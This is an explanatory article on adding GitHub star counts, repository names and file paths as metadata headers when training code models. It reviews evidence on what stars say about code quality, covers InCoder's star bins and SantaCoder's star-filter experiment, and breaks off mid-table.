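# Stars, repository names and file paths as metadata in the training of code models

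## Why code models are given information about where a file came from

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. To build one, companies and research groups collect huge amounts of source code and train a neural network to continue it. Most of the code comes from GitHub, a website where programmers publish their projects. GitHub keeps each project in a repository, a named folder of files with a recorded history. Any user can star a repository to bookmark it, and a star is also loosely a sign of approval.

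From 2022 on, several groups added the name of a file's repository, its path, or a rough count of the repository's stars above the file's code in the training text. Someone using such a model can put the same kind of lines at the top of a request, for example to label the code as coming from a repository with more than a thousand stars, hoping to get better code than the model would write without them.

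### Training on public code

Before training, software splits each file into tokens: short pieces of text such as a word, an operator or a run of spaces. The model reads them from left to right and at every position assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Multiplying along the file gives the probability of the whole:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights to maximize the probability it assigns to the collected files. The model scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in the data, whether or not the code works. If seven in ten programmers forget to check for an empty list in some situation, the model does best by giving the version without the check a probability of 0.7.

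Codex, the OpenAI model whose descendants powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, is the classic example of a code model that imitates its training data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 159 GB of Python from 54 million repositories. They expected the resulting model to write code as similar as possible to that collection, and the resemblance could be very close. For example, a variant that wrote docstrings, the descriptions programmers put inside functions, produced "I just found this function online" as one of its descriptions.

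Models also pick up more mundane bad habits from human code. Programmers use "code smell" for a feature that causes no immediate failure but makes a program hard to read or change, such as a function with a dozen parameters. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) describes such smells as pervasive in software projects and in a widely used training dataset, and blames tight deadlines, inexperience, and experts who ignore the smells because the code still runs. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) finds that the smells in model-written code correlate strongly with those in human code, and suggests that they come from the training data. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since a hard task may lead both people and models to write clumsy code. But one would expect a model trained to predict the next token to reproduce the smells in its training data, and *A Survey of Bugs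 in AI-Generated Code* (2025) likewise counts the quality of that data among the main influences on how buggy a model's output is.

### The buggy-prompt test and its successors

In 2021 Chen and colleagues ran a small experiment on the difference between imitating code and writing good code. For each of 30 short programming problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error. These programs usually ran without an error message but gave a wrong answer. They then put three worked examples before each of 158 test problems. The examples were correct in one condition and contained the subtle bugs in another. A further condition had no examples.

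Codex wrote worse code when the examples before a problem contained bugs than when they were correct, even though the bugs were in other functions and the problem was the same. The gap grew with model size. Instructing Codex to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs narrowed the gap only slightly. Even with no examples before the problem, Codex wrote worse code than it could have.

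Chen and colleagues thought that unfamiliar input was unlikely to explain much of the result, because GitHub is full of bugs of this sort. The trend with size also fits their reading, since larger models are better predictors and sloppy code is usually followed by more sloppy code. Correct examples raised the quality of the output, so the model was able to write better code, and how much of that ability it showed depended on the context.

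Later work found the same tendency in other models. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023) moved the bug into the function that the model had to finish by flipping one operator, such as changing a plus to a minus. The 2-billion-parameter version of CodeGen, an open model, correctly completed 54.9% of the functions with clean beginnings and 3.1% of those with altered ones. It did better with no beginning at all, at 9.3%. This test is harsher than the one for Codex but isolates the tendency less well, because a wrong first half can make a correct program hard to reach with any continuation.

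*Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs* (Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues, 2023) tested Codex and similar models on 16,899 real one-statement bugs from Java projects, each paired with the fix a programmer later made. Given the code up to the faulty line, the models reproduced the known bug up to twice as often as the known fix. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) ran a comparable test on seven models. GPT-4 got 29.85% of ordinary lines right, but 12.27% of lines with a history of bugs. On average, 44.44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical one, and for GPT-4o the share was 82.61%. These figures don't measure everyday error rates, since every line in the bug collections is one that someone had already gotten wrong.

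*Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the models copied these bugs from their training files or produced them as the natural thing to write. It checked the Java bugs against the Stack v2, a public collection of code on which several open models trained. For 67% of the bug-and-fix pairs, neither version appeared there. Only the fix appeared for 14% of pairs, and only the bug for 7%. The models still wrote the bug more often than the fix in every group, and most often where the training data held only the bug. Copying therefore explains some of the bugs, but perhaps not most of them.

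In the same study, Al-Kaswan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the models gave to the buggy and fixed versions. Judged by the least likely token in each version, the fix scored higher in 68 to 79% of pairs. Judged by the average token, the bug scored higher whenever the training data held only the bug. The evidence is mixed, but on at least some measures the fix is not improbable, which hints that the models could often produce it.

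Simply asking a model for high-quality code is still a weak remedy. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared techniques on current models and found that automatic code checkers flagged more issues when a single request included quality instructions than when it didn't. On one security benchmark, frontier agents still wrote code that worked but was insecure in about four in ten tasks.

### The metadata header

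Chen and colleagues proposed several solutions, including removing bad code from the training data. Another was to keep the bad code, label every file by quality, and put the "high quality" label in the prompt when someone uses the model.

Nobody has graded all of GitHub by hand, so the label has to come from something that already exists. A metadata header is text in front of a training file that states facts about it. An invented example, with the fields in plain words:

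```
repository: acme/textkit
path: src/textkit/slug.py
stars: 1000+

def slugify(title):
    """Turn a title into a lowercase, hyphenated string."""
    return "-".join(title.lower().split())
```

The first three lines are the header. Real training files usually mark each field with a sentinel token, a reserved item in the model's vocabulary that identifies what follows. The star count here is given as a star bin, a range treated as one label, so that the model doesn't have to learn about 1,204 stars and 1,205 stars separately. Designers also leave fields out of many files at random so that the model works without them. In *StarCoder*, Li, Ben Allal and colleagues (2023) included each field in only one file in five.

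Since the header comes first, every token of code that follows is a prediction given the header. What the model learns is a conditional distribution, and Bayes' rule shows what is in it. Write m for the header:

p(code | m) = p(code) × p(m | code) / p(m)

The first factor, p(code), is the probability that the model would write this code without the header. The second is the probability that a file with this code carries this header. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding the header therefore shifts the model's output towards code that tends to carry that header.

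Suppose that programmers write a careless version of a function 80% of the time and a careful version 20% of the time, and that 1% of files with the careless version and 3% of files with the careful one come from repositories with over 1,000 stars. Then p(m), the probability that a file has the header for over 1,000 stars, is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.014. Given that header, the probability of the careful version is 0.006 / 0.014, or about 43%. This is roughly double the original 20%, but the careless version is still more likely.

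Under the formula, the header can help as long as stars and good code go together in the training data. Stars need not cause good code or even be a reasonable reward for it. If the two don't go together, p(m | code) is the same for both versions and the header changes nothing. The header also makes other common features of popular repositories more likely, which may include long licence notices or a particular style of comment. It can only shift probability among programs that already have some probability under the model, so it doesn't help with a problem that the model cannot solve.

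The formula should also include the user's request, on the right of every bar. The result then depends on whether stars go with better code among files that contain this sort of request. The model may have seen few examples of a beginner's exercise under the name of a famous repository.

It is fairly well established that labels can work in principle for text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained language models on text labelled by how well it matched human preferences, then conditioned them on the good label. This cut the rate of undesirable output by up to a factor of ten and preserved performance on other tasks. Their labels came from a model that had scored the text itself, whereas a star count belongs to a whole repository, so a neglected test script gets the same count as every other file in it.

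### Filter, label or prediction

Developers have used star counts in three ways, one of which is to filter the training data. A star filter drops every file from repositories below some threshold before training starts. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) notes that the Pile, a large text collection behind several early open models, took its GitHub code from repositories with more than 100 stars. The makers of SantaCoder and OpenCoder later tested similar filters. Because a filter only affects which files the model is trained on, users have no star count to set when they prompt it.

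Developers can put a label in front of the code without discarding any files. The model trains on both popular and obscure files, and the user picks the label later.

The star count can also come after the code, so that the model learns to estimate it from the finished file. *InCoder* (Fried, Aghajanyan and colleagues, 2023) placed half of its metadata after the code and the other half in front. A label in front teaches the model p(code | m) directly, whereas a count at the end teaches it p(m | code), the reweighting factor in the formula. One could in principle use that factor to sort candidate programs by how popular they look.

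### What the evidence has to decide

"Headers help" can mean three different things, and a result for one of them says little about the others.

Training with metadata headers may produce a better model even for users who never supply a header. Testing this requires an ablation, an experiment that compares two versions differing in a single ingredient. Researchers would train two models on the same code in the same way, one with headers and one without, and then test both on prompts that contain no header.

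Metadata headers may steer a code model's output. A researcher can test this with just one model by changing the header, keeping the request the same, and checking whether the code changes in any way, such as in style, choice of libraries or language.

It can also mean that a high star count in particular improves the output. To test this, researchers again use one model, give it the same problems with a high count, a low count and no header, and measure how good the programs are. A model could be perfectly steerable and still fail this test, for example if a count of "1000+" led it to add licence notices but not to write fewer bugs.

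The usual measure is whether programs pass tests. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues introduced along with Codex, has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each gives the model the first line of a function and a description, and an average of 7.7 tests check the result. MBPP, from Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, is another set of short Python problems with tests. Scores come as pass@k, the share of problems solved when any one of k generated programs passes all the tests. To estimate it with less noise, researchers generate n programs per problem, count the c correct ones, and average this over all problems:

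pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs out of n, so the fraction is the chance that a random choice of k contains no correct program. If 50 of 200 programs are correct, a problem scores 25% on pass@1 and about 95% on pass@10. Each HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so a gain of one or two points from a header is equivalent to solving about two or three more problems.

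Some tests leave a gap in the middle of a program. Fill-in-the-middle training prepares a model for this by cutting a file into a beginning, a middle and an end, and moving the middle to the back. Markers show where the middle was and where it now starts, and the model trains on the rearranged text in the ordinary way. A user can then supply the code on both sides of a gap and have the model fill it. When Fried and colleagues removed single lines from HumanEval solutions, their model restored a working program 69.0% of the time with code from both sides and 48.2% of the time with only the code before the gap. In StarCoder's training files, the cutting applied only to the code, so the header stayed in front.

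HumanEval and MBPP are saturated for current models, and Kadam considers even their extended versions useful only for comparison with earlier work. The models with star headers still had room to improve on them. StarCoderBase, the general version of StarCoder, scored 30.4% on HumanEval and 49.0% on MBPP. The more serious problem is that passing tests is a narrow measure of good code. If popular repositories differ from obscure ones mainly in readable names and sensible structure, a "1000+" label could improve the code just as its user hoped without changing pass@1.

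## What a repository's star count says about its code

How strongly star counts correlate with code quality depends partly on why people give stars. Koch, Klein and Johns (2024) note in *The Fault in Our Stars* that GitHub's documentation describes starring as a way to keep track of interesting projects. A user can star a repository with one click, without having read or run its code.

Many people treat a repository's star count as a sign of quality. *Adoption and Evolution of Code Style and Best Programming Practices* (2026) used 1,036 of the most starred Java repositories as its sample of high-quality projects. In the survey behind *Developers' Perception* (2024), programmers who ranked several libraries for reading XML files named the number of stars among their main criteria.

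### Why people star repositories

For *What's in a GitHub Star?* (2018), Borges and Valente emailed 4,370 developers who had each recently starred one of GitHub's 5,000 most starred repositories, and 791 replied. Respondents could give more than one reason for starring a project. 52.5% liked it, 51.1% wanted to find it again later, and 36.7% had used it or were using it. Nearly two thirds didn't mention using the project.

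In a survey by Borges and Valente, 73% of developers said they consider a project's star count before using or contributing to it. One of these developers noticed only orders of magnitude, such as hundreds versus thousands of stars, which is roughly the information a star bin keeps.

Stars depend a lot on publicity. Borges and Valente grouped the repositories by their growth in stars over a year. Most (58.2%) grew slowly, typically by about 20%, while 2.3% went viral and typically grew by more than 1,300%. One viral repository, which holds the source code of the Apollo 11 guidance computer, gained 19,270 stars in two weeks. Of the 22 developers of viral projects who explained their growth, 16 credited posts on social media and 6 credited the quality of the code or documentation. Among 33 developers of projects with moderate growth, 15 mentioned promotion and only 2 mentioned quality. The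 samples are small and the developers were guessing at causes, but they had good reason to credit their own code.

People rarely take stars back, so an abandoned project keeps its count. When Borges and Valente asked 26 developers why their projects were growing slowly, 14 answered that the project was unmaintained or had little activity. All of those projects already had well over a thousand stars.

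Borges and Valente warn researchers against choosing projects by stars alone, since this may favor good marketing over good engineering. It also brings in repositories that aren't software. Tutorials, books and lists of links made up 8.6% of the 5,000 repositories in their data. One repository that exists only to teach people how to copy a repository had almost 10,000 stars. Such material is more common at the very top. ClickHouse's *Everything You Always Wanted To Know About GitHub* ranks the web library React tenth, behind nine repositories that are mostly lists, guides and study plans.

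### Fake stars

Some stars come from automated accounts or from people who are paid to give them. Merchants sell these stars in batches, usually of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) introduces StarScout, a tool that looks for them in a public archive of GitHub events.

StarScout searches for two patterns. One is the throwaway account, which stars a single repository and takes at most one other action there on the same day. The other is a group of accounts that act together. StarScout flags a group if it includes at least 50 accounts and 10 repositories, and each repository received stars from at least 25 of the accounts within 30 days. Fake accounts also star well-known projects as camouflage, so He and colleagues added a further test before concluding that someone had probably bought stars for a repository. In at least one month,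 the repository must have gained more than 50 suspected stars, and these must be over half of the stars it gained that month. Suspected stars must also make up more than 10% of its stars overall.

The tool flagged 6.0 million stars given between July 2019 and December 2024, just under 2% of all stars given in that time. The first version of the paper, *4.5 Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub*, had a lower count because it covered less data. After the further test, 18,617 repositories remained. The problem grew quickly in 2024. In July, 16.66% of the repositories that gained at least 50 stars had a suspected campaign.

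He and colleagues could not check individual stars, so they tested the tool indirectly. It flagged 81% of the repositories in a known malware campaign. GitHub had also deleted 90% of the repositories that the tool flagged, compared with 5% of a random sample with at least 50 stars. This is good evidence that most of the flagged repositories were doing something illegitimate, but the tool's thresholds are a matter of judgment, and it probably flagged some innocent projects too.

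Bought stars have probably done limited damage to training data so far. About 84% of the repositories with suspected campaigns were active for less than ten days, and the deleted ones mostly had names advertising pirated software, cryptocurrency bots and game cheats. A single snapshot of GitHub would miss most of them. StarCoder came out in 2023, before the surge. But bought stars can put a project in a high star-count bin. He et al. found 738 published software packages linked to repositories with suspected campaigns, and a quarter of these packages had repositories with at least 1,235 stars.

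Fake stars are still in use. In June 2026 Mascellino reported in *Fake GitHub Stars and AI Videos Mask a Crypto Clipper* on cryptocurrency-stealing malware disguised with them. A newer count on the scale of StarScout's would be hard to make because, according to ClickHouse, the archive StarScout used has missed most star events since the middle of 2025. GitHub now offers a history of each repository's stars, which Cuilty and Iyer (2026) describe in *From 2,500 requests to 24*, but it leaves out who gave them, which StarScout's method requires.

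### Stars and measured code quality

Honest stars could still go with good code. The studies that compare the two disagree, partly because they measure different things.

*Evaluating Code Metrics in GitHub Repositories Related to Fake News and Misinformation* (2023) reports the most favorable result, a strong positive correlation between stars and the Maintainability Index, which uses features such as length and complexity to estimate how easily people can change a program. The correlation was statistically significant in all of the study's models. However, the repositories all accompanied research on one topic, and people may have starred them because of the paper. Popular repositories also had fewer comments, so a model that learned this pattern might write fewer comments when given a high star count.

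A high star count is also strong evidence that a repository holds real software. Munaiah, Kroh and colleagues (2017), in *Curating GitHub for Engineered Software Projects*, tried to separate properly engineered software from the coursework, experiments and personal files that fill much of GitHub. Of the repositories that passed a threshold of ten stars, 97% were engineered projects. But only 32% of the engineered projects in the sample passed it, so a low count is weak evidence that a repository isn't one.

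*To the Attention of Mobile Software Developers* (2019) studied 1,000 open-source Android apps, 41% of which had automated tests, and found almost no relation between stars and testing. A randomly chosen app with tests had more stars than a randomly chosen app without them 52.7% of the time, where 50% would mean no relation. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.213), and the two groups' median star counts were three apart. Stars therefore indicated little about testing, even though the apps with tests had somewhat cleaner code. An automatic checker found 18% more minor issues per file in the apps without tests.

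In one comparison, popular projects even scored worse on a measure of code quality. *The Corrective Commit Probability Code Quality Metric* (2020) estimates the share of a project's recorded changes that fix bugs, and treats a high share as a sign of poor quality. It compares projects that have more than 7,481 stars with less popular projects from the same organization. In all six organizations, the share was higher for the popular projects, by 12% to 44%. At Google, the popular projects averaged 0.32 and the others 0.25.

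The paper suggests that more users find more of the bugs that exist, not that Google's most popular projects are its worst. Another of its results supports this reading. When a project's core developers left, the share of bug fixes fell by five percentage points, although the code had presumably not improved. The comparison is small, with between three and ten highly starred projects per organization. Still, it shows why recorded defects are a poor way to judge whether highly starred projects have better code, since popularity changes how many defects people record.

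This evidence supports treating stars as a sign that a project is serious and used. Koch and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.61 between a library's stars and the number of websites using it, in a sample of only 58 JavaScript libraries. There is much less evidence that highly starred code is well written.

### One count for every file

A header gives every file its repository's star count, so the main program gets the same number as a library someone copied in years ago, generated code, and test files that may contain deliberately invalid input.

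This weakens any correlation that exists between repositories. Give every file a quality score, and split the score into the average for its repository and the file's deviation from that average. All the files in a repository share one star count, so the deviations are uncorrelated with stars. Let r be the correlation between the count and the repository averages, with each repository weighted by its number of files. Let v be the share of the total variance in quality that lies between repositories. Then:

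correlation between stars and file quality = r × √v

If the correlation r between a repository's stars and the average quality of its files were 0.4, and a quarter of the variance in file quality lay between repositories, the correlation between stars and the quality of individual files would be 0.4 × √0.25 = 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the correlation for files is never larger than r, and it is smaller whenever quality varies within repositories.

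Code quality varies from file to file, at least as far as it can be measured at that level. In *Follow Your Nose*, Amit, Ben Ezra and Feitelson (2021) examined 31,687 Java files from 677 active repositories. They identified a small set of code smells that might cause problems, and files without these smells were 50% more likely to be of high quality. A star count can't reflect such differences within a repository because all the files share it, so a label would have to be based on the file itself.

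The same code can also have several star counts. Koch and colleagues give the example of Highcharts, a JavaScript charting library. Its package pointed to a secondary repository with 203 stars, while the main repository had 11,683. Copies of whole projects have their own star counts too. A version of the Linux kernel for the Raspberry Pi, a small computer, had 3,414 stars in Borges and Valente's data, and thousands of private copies of popular projects have none. If the builders of a training set keep only one copy of each file, the file's star count depends on which copy they keep.

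Project size can also distort what a model learns from star labels. In the sample of Java projects in *An Empirical Study of Java Code Improvements* (2025), the low-popularity group averaged 18,000 lines of code per project and the high-popularity group averaged 113,000. A few very large projects can therefore supply much of the text under a high star label. The model may then associate that label with patterns common in large codebases, such as calls to a project's own helper functions, and these patterns don't help with a short standalone exercise.

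### Age, language and field

If a model did write better code after a high star count, the reason might be something else that popular repositories have in common.

Programming language is the most obvious confounder. JavaScript was the main language of 31.1% of Borges and Valente's top 5,000 repositories, followed by Java with 10.4%. Language matters less once the model has seen the user's request, which usually determines it. The type of software is harder to rule out. Web libraries and frameworks made up 30.7% of the same repositories, and if a header pushes a model towards web code, the effect could easily be mistaken for a change in quality.

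A new repository has had little time to collect stars, but among the top 5,000 repositories, Borges and Valente found practically no correlation between stars and age (0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1). Every repository in that group had at least 1,596 stars and would fall in a single "1000+" bin, so the result can't show whether repositories in that bin are older than those with no stars. Age may matter for quality too. In the study of bug fixes, the average share of bug fixes rose from 0.18 in a project's first year to 0.23 after ten years. Older code also tends to use older versions of libraries, so it may be sound and still fail to run today.

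Separating these influences would require comparing files of the same age, language, field and size. None of the studies above matches files on all four.

### How much a weak signal can do

The best argument for using stars is that GitHub already counts them for every public repository, whereas running tests on hundreds of millions of files would take a lot of computation and often be impossible. *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies* (2021) calls stars a poor proxy for quality but still uses a minimum of ten as a reasonable compromise, because fewer than 5% of Java repositories have that many.

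The case for using star counts is stronger for labeling code than for filtering it. A filter with a ten-star cutoff would discard about two thirds of the engineered projects in Munaiah and colleagues' sample, while labeling would keep them. Labels can also be wrong about individual files and still be useful, as long as code quality differs on average between labels.

As an invented example, suppose that 50% of all training files are sound, but 60% of those in repositories with over 1,000 stars are. Even if the model perfectly learned this difference and followed the header, asking for "1000+" would raise the share of sound code it writes only from 50% to 60%. Training data can also be labeled for correctness, as it was for AlphaCode, DeepMind's contest-programming model. A perfect label of this kind could raise the share to 100%.

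Suppose that 50% of all files are sound, that 60% of files in popular repositories are sound, and that popular repositories hold 5% of all files. The share of sound files among the rest is then (0.50 − 0.05 × 0.60) / 0.95, or about 49.5%. Labelling a request as unpopular would hardly make the output worse than leaving the label out, since most code comes from unpopular repositories.

Ten percentage points would be a large gain for one extra line in a prompt. On HumanEval it would mean about 16 more problems solved, if soundness translated directly into passing tests. A model that moved only a quarter of the way towards the popular files would gain 2.5 points, or about four problems. With one attempt per problem, the standard deviation from random sampling alone can be as high as 3.9 points, so an experimenter would need many attempts per problem to detect so small a gain.

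## InCoder: star counts in six bins, placed before or after the file

InCoder is a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on files with a star label. The label is based on how a repository ranks against others rather than on fixed star counts, and it comes after the code as often as before it. Fried and colleagues, who built InCoder at Facebook and several universities, published no test of whether the label improves the model's code.

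InCoder's training code came from about 670,000 GitHub and GitLab repositories, collected up to December 2021. All had permissive licences, and most consisted mainly of Python, JavaScript or Jupyter notebooks. After cleaning, 159 GB of code remained, 52 GB of it Python. The researchers added 57 GB from Stack Overflow. None of the filters they describe used stars, so projects with few stars stayed in.

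Removing duplicate files shrank InCoder's collection from 1 TB to 250 GB. Much of the removed material was copied libraries and boilerplate. The software recorded which files it had already processed, so each file presumably kept the star count of its first copy.

### The tags around a file

A code file in InCoder's training data has up to four metadata fields: its name, its extension, the site it came from and, for GitHub files, a star label. The extension stands in for the programming language. No field gives the repository's name, and the file name in the published example includes no folder path.

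Shortened, that example looks like this:

```
[ file ext=.py source=github ]
def count_words(filename):
    ...
[/ file filename=string_utils.py dstars=4 ]
```

The square brackets stand for InCoder's own delimiters, which pair an angle bracket with a vertical bar. The opening and closing tags each contain two fields. The "d" in "dstars" probably means "discretized", and the 4 is a bin number, not a count of stars.

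Notebooks have extra tags that separate text cells from code cells. Each question and answer on a Stack Overflow page has its own pair of tags, which hold its topics (such as "python,django") and a label for its vote count.

Fried and colleagues cite two earlier models as precedents for generating text from attributes. CTRL (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained on text that began with a label for its source or type, so users could choose the kind of text by choosing the label. Grover (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) wrote news articles from fields such as the headline, author, date and website, and could also produce a missing field from the rest of the article. InCoder can likewise generate code from its attributes and predict a missing attribute from the code.

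### Six bins by rank

The star labels run from 0 to 5. Label 0 covers repositories up to the median star count, and label 1 covers the next quarter. Labels 2, 3 and 4 each cover half of the repositories that remain above the previous label, and label 5 covers the rest.

| Label | Percentile of star count | Share of repositories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 50 to 75 | 25% |
| 2 | 75 to 87.5 | 12.5% |
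| 3 | 87.5 to 93.75 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 93.75 to 96.875 | 3.125% |
| 5 | 96.875 to 100 | 3.125% |

If q is the fraction of repositories that a given repository outranks, its label is:

label = min(5, ⌊−log₂(1 − q)⌋)

The half-brackets mean rounding down. A repository that outranks 90% of the others has −log₂(0.1) ≈ 3.32, so it gets label 3.

Under a rule like this, the top label covers about one repository in 32 whatever the star counts are, so the model should see a fair number of examples of it. But the label has no fixed meaning outside the dataset. Fried and colleagues don't give the star counts at the boundaries, so someone who wants code like that of a project with 1,000 stars can only guess that the right label is 5. StarCoder, which came later, avoids this problem by using bins with fixed limits.

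The top bin may also be less exclusive than it sounds. If InCoder's repositories were like the Java ones in *Sampling Projects in GitHub for MSR Studies*, of which fewer than 5% had ten or more stars, label 4 would begin below ten stars, and label 5 would group projects with a few dozen stars with GitHub's most famous. The real boundaries are probably higher, since projects with an open-source licence tend to be more serious, but it's hard to say by how much.

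Ties cause a problem at the low end of the star counts. If 60% of the repositories had no stars, the median would fall among them, and any rule based on the count would have to give them all the same label. The shares in the table would then no longer hold exactly. They are also shares of repositories, not of the training text, in which large projects weigh more.

The researchers binned Stack Overflow votes in the same way. Here the label fits the text better, because people vote on a particular question or answer rather than a whole repository. But the researchers left out answers with negative scores and kept at most ten answers per question, taken in order of score. The lowest vote label therefore marks answers that few people had voted for, not answers that readers had rejected.

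### Before or after the code

For every field, a virtual coin toss decides whether it goes in the opening tag or the closing tag. The order of the fields is random too, so that a user can supply them in any order. The file above has its star label at the end. With a different toss for that one field, the same file would look like this:

```
[ file dstars=4 ext=.py source=github ]
def count_words(filename):
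    ...
[/ file filename=string_utils.py ]
```

The model trains on the tags as well as the code. Write s for the star label and c for the code, and leave the other fields aside. With the label in front, training raises the product

p(s) × p(c | s)

In this version the model first learns how common each label is, and then what code looks like given the label. With the label at the end, training raises

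p(c) × p(s | c)

Now the model learns to write the code without knowing the label, and then to estimate the label from the finished code.

The probability of the label times the probability of the code given the label equals the joint probability of the two, as does the probability of the code times the probability of the label given the code. A perfect model would therefore give the same answer either way, but a real model learns the two directions from different examples and may not keep them consistent. This would be easy to check by computing both products for some files and comparing them, but Fried and colleagues don't report doing so.

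For code generation, placing a field after the file has the same effect as omitting it. In half of the GitHub files, the model learns to predict the code without seeing a star label first. These files are chosen at random, so a missing label at the start of a GitHub file carries no information about the repository's popularity. StarCoder omits fields at random, which also prepares the model for prompts without them, but it never trains the model to predict a star count from the code.

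If the tosses for the four fields are independent, one GitHub file in 16 has nothing in its opening tag, and another one in 16 has only the extension. The star label and the extension appear together in a quarter of the opening tags. A user who wants Python code from a popular project would therefore write an opening tag with "ext=.py" and "dstars=5", a combination that should have appeared often in training.

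InCoder handled at most 2,048 tokens at a time. In a long file, a star label at the start can therefore influence only about the first 2,048 tokens, and the model has to predict a label at the end from a similar number of tokens before it. This hardly matters for a short script, but in a file of several thousand lines, most of the code is too far from the label to fit in the same context window.

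### Guessing how popular a file is

One could get a popularity estimate from InCoder in a single pass by giving it a file, starting the closing tag, and reading off the probabilities of the digits 0 to 5 after "dstars=". One could use the estimate to sort candidate programs or to look for features that the model associates with stars.

The label with the highest probability would often be the wrong thing to look at, because low labels are so much more common. Suppose that a program is four times as likely under label 5 as it is on average, and half as likely under label 0. If files are spread over the labels in the same proportions as repositories, then:

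p(5 | code) = 4 × 3.125% = 12.5%

p(0 | code) = 0.5 × 50% = 25%

The program strongly resembles popular code, yet the model should still assign label 0 twice the probability of label 5. It would be better to rank candidates by directly comparing their probabilities for label 5.

InCoder can also predict metadata by infilling, its form of fill-in-the-middle, because the gap can be in a tag. In an example by Fried and colleagues, the model gets the body of a Stack Overflow question about limiting a program's memory use on a shared graphics processor. It fills in the topics "tensorflow" and "gpu" and a suitable title. This is a single example, and it concerns topics, which are usually much easier to guess from the text than popularity. There is no published figure for how well InCoder predicts stars or votes.

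A label in the closing tag normally comes too late to affect the code. But during infilling, when the model fills a gap in the middle of a file, its context can include the closing tag, so a user could ask for popular code with a label at either end.

### Metadata in the experiments

Fried and colleagues put metadata before the prompt in all their generation experiments to indicate that the code should be Python. In its documentation for a code benchmarking tool, the computing company Cerebras gives InCoder's prefix as a file tag containing only the extension ".py". So the usual way to test InCoder gives no star count.

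With the Python prefix, InCoder solved 15.2% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt (pass@1) and 47.0% within a hundred attempts. On MBPP it solved 19.4%. There is no corresponding score without the prefix. The prefix may have mattered more on MBPP, where the prompt only described the task, than on HumanEval, where the prompt included the first line of a Python function and left little doubt about the language.

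The clearest evidence that InCoder's metadata affects its output is an example with two file extensions. Under each, the model received the same comment, which called for counting the words in all files in the current directory. It wrote a Python script with ".py" and a one-line shell command with ".sh", so the extension evidently influenced the output. But neither program did quite what the comment asked. The Python script covered only files ending in ".in", and the shell command covered only ".txt" files and cut its list off after 20 lines.

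In another example with vote labels, a user asks for a Python function that turns "snake_case" names into "CamelCase". The model first generates an answer that suggests Python's built-in "title" method, with the false claim that it turns "my_snake_case" into "MySnakeCase". The method actually leaves the underscores in place. After the user adds a comment pointing this out, the model fills in a new answer that works. The closing tag of both answers has vote label 3, which corresponds roughly to answers in the top eighth but below the top sixteenth, so the improvement must come from the comment or from chance.

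No test in the paper varies the star label. The ablations compare training objectives, model sizes and datasets, and none removes the metadata. In one ablation, adding Stack Overflow text, which came with vote labels, to a Python-only training set raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 5% to 9% on HumanEval and from 6.1% to 9.8% on MBPP. This experiment can't show whether the labels contributed, because the added text also more than doubled the amount of training data and contained many explanations in English, to which Fried and colleagues attribute the gain.

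The model card, Facebook's *InCoder 6B*, explains how to load the model and convert text to tokens but doesn't mention the star label. The README that Fried and colleagues published with their example code doesn't mention it either.

The researchers could have tested the star label without further training. For HumanEval, they generated 200 programs for each of the 164 problems, or 32,800 in all. At a pass rate of about 15%, the standard deviation from random sampling is at most 0.2 percentage points for one score and about 0.3 for the difference between two. Running the benchmark once with "dstars=0" and once with "dstars=5" would therefore have revealed an effect of one percentage point on these problems. Facebook released the model's weights, so anyone with a suitable graphics processor could still run this test.

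## SantaCoder and OpenCoder: training only on starred repositories

The best evidence on starred code as training data comes from two experiments, one in SantaCoder and one in OpenCoder. In both, a model trained only on files from repositories with at least five stars wrote worse code than a model trained without that filter.

### The SantaCoder experiment

BigCode, the open research collaboration that later built StarCoder, ran one of these experiments in late 2022. In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a series of 1.1-billion-parameter models on Python, Java and JavaScript. The paper's subtitle, "don't reach for the stars!", refers to its most surprising result, that training only on files from repositories with five or more GitHub stars made performance significantly worse.

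The researchers trained the baseline model on 268 GB of code from an early version of the Stack, after removing near-duplicates and any file that contained test samples from the benchmarks. They then made four smaller training sets, each with one further filter, and trained a model on each. Every model was trained on 118 billion tokens, which took 3.1 days on 96 graphics processors.

The star filter dropped files from repositories with fewer than five stars, because Ben Allal and colleagues thought a lower count wouldn't indicate popularity. More than 40% of the files came from repositories with no stars. Raising the threshold to ten would have removed only another 5% of the data.

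The other filters removed files with very few or very many comments, more near-duplicates, and files with unusually few characters per token. Most of the files in this last group were of poor quality.

| Training set | Python (GB) | Java (GB) | JavaScript (GB) | Total (GB) | Passes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.6 | 110 | 82.7 | 268.3 | 1.3 |
| Five or more stars | 26.6 | 35.8 | 20.8 | 83.2 | 4.3 |
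| Comment filter | 65.6 | 92.7 | 57.5 | 215.8 | 1.6 |
| More near-duplicates removed | 62.0 | 88.4 | 65.1 | 215.5 | 1.6 |
| Characters per token | 72.5 | 105.5 | 76.4 | 254.4 | 1.4 |

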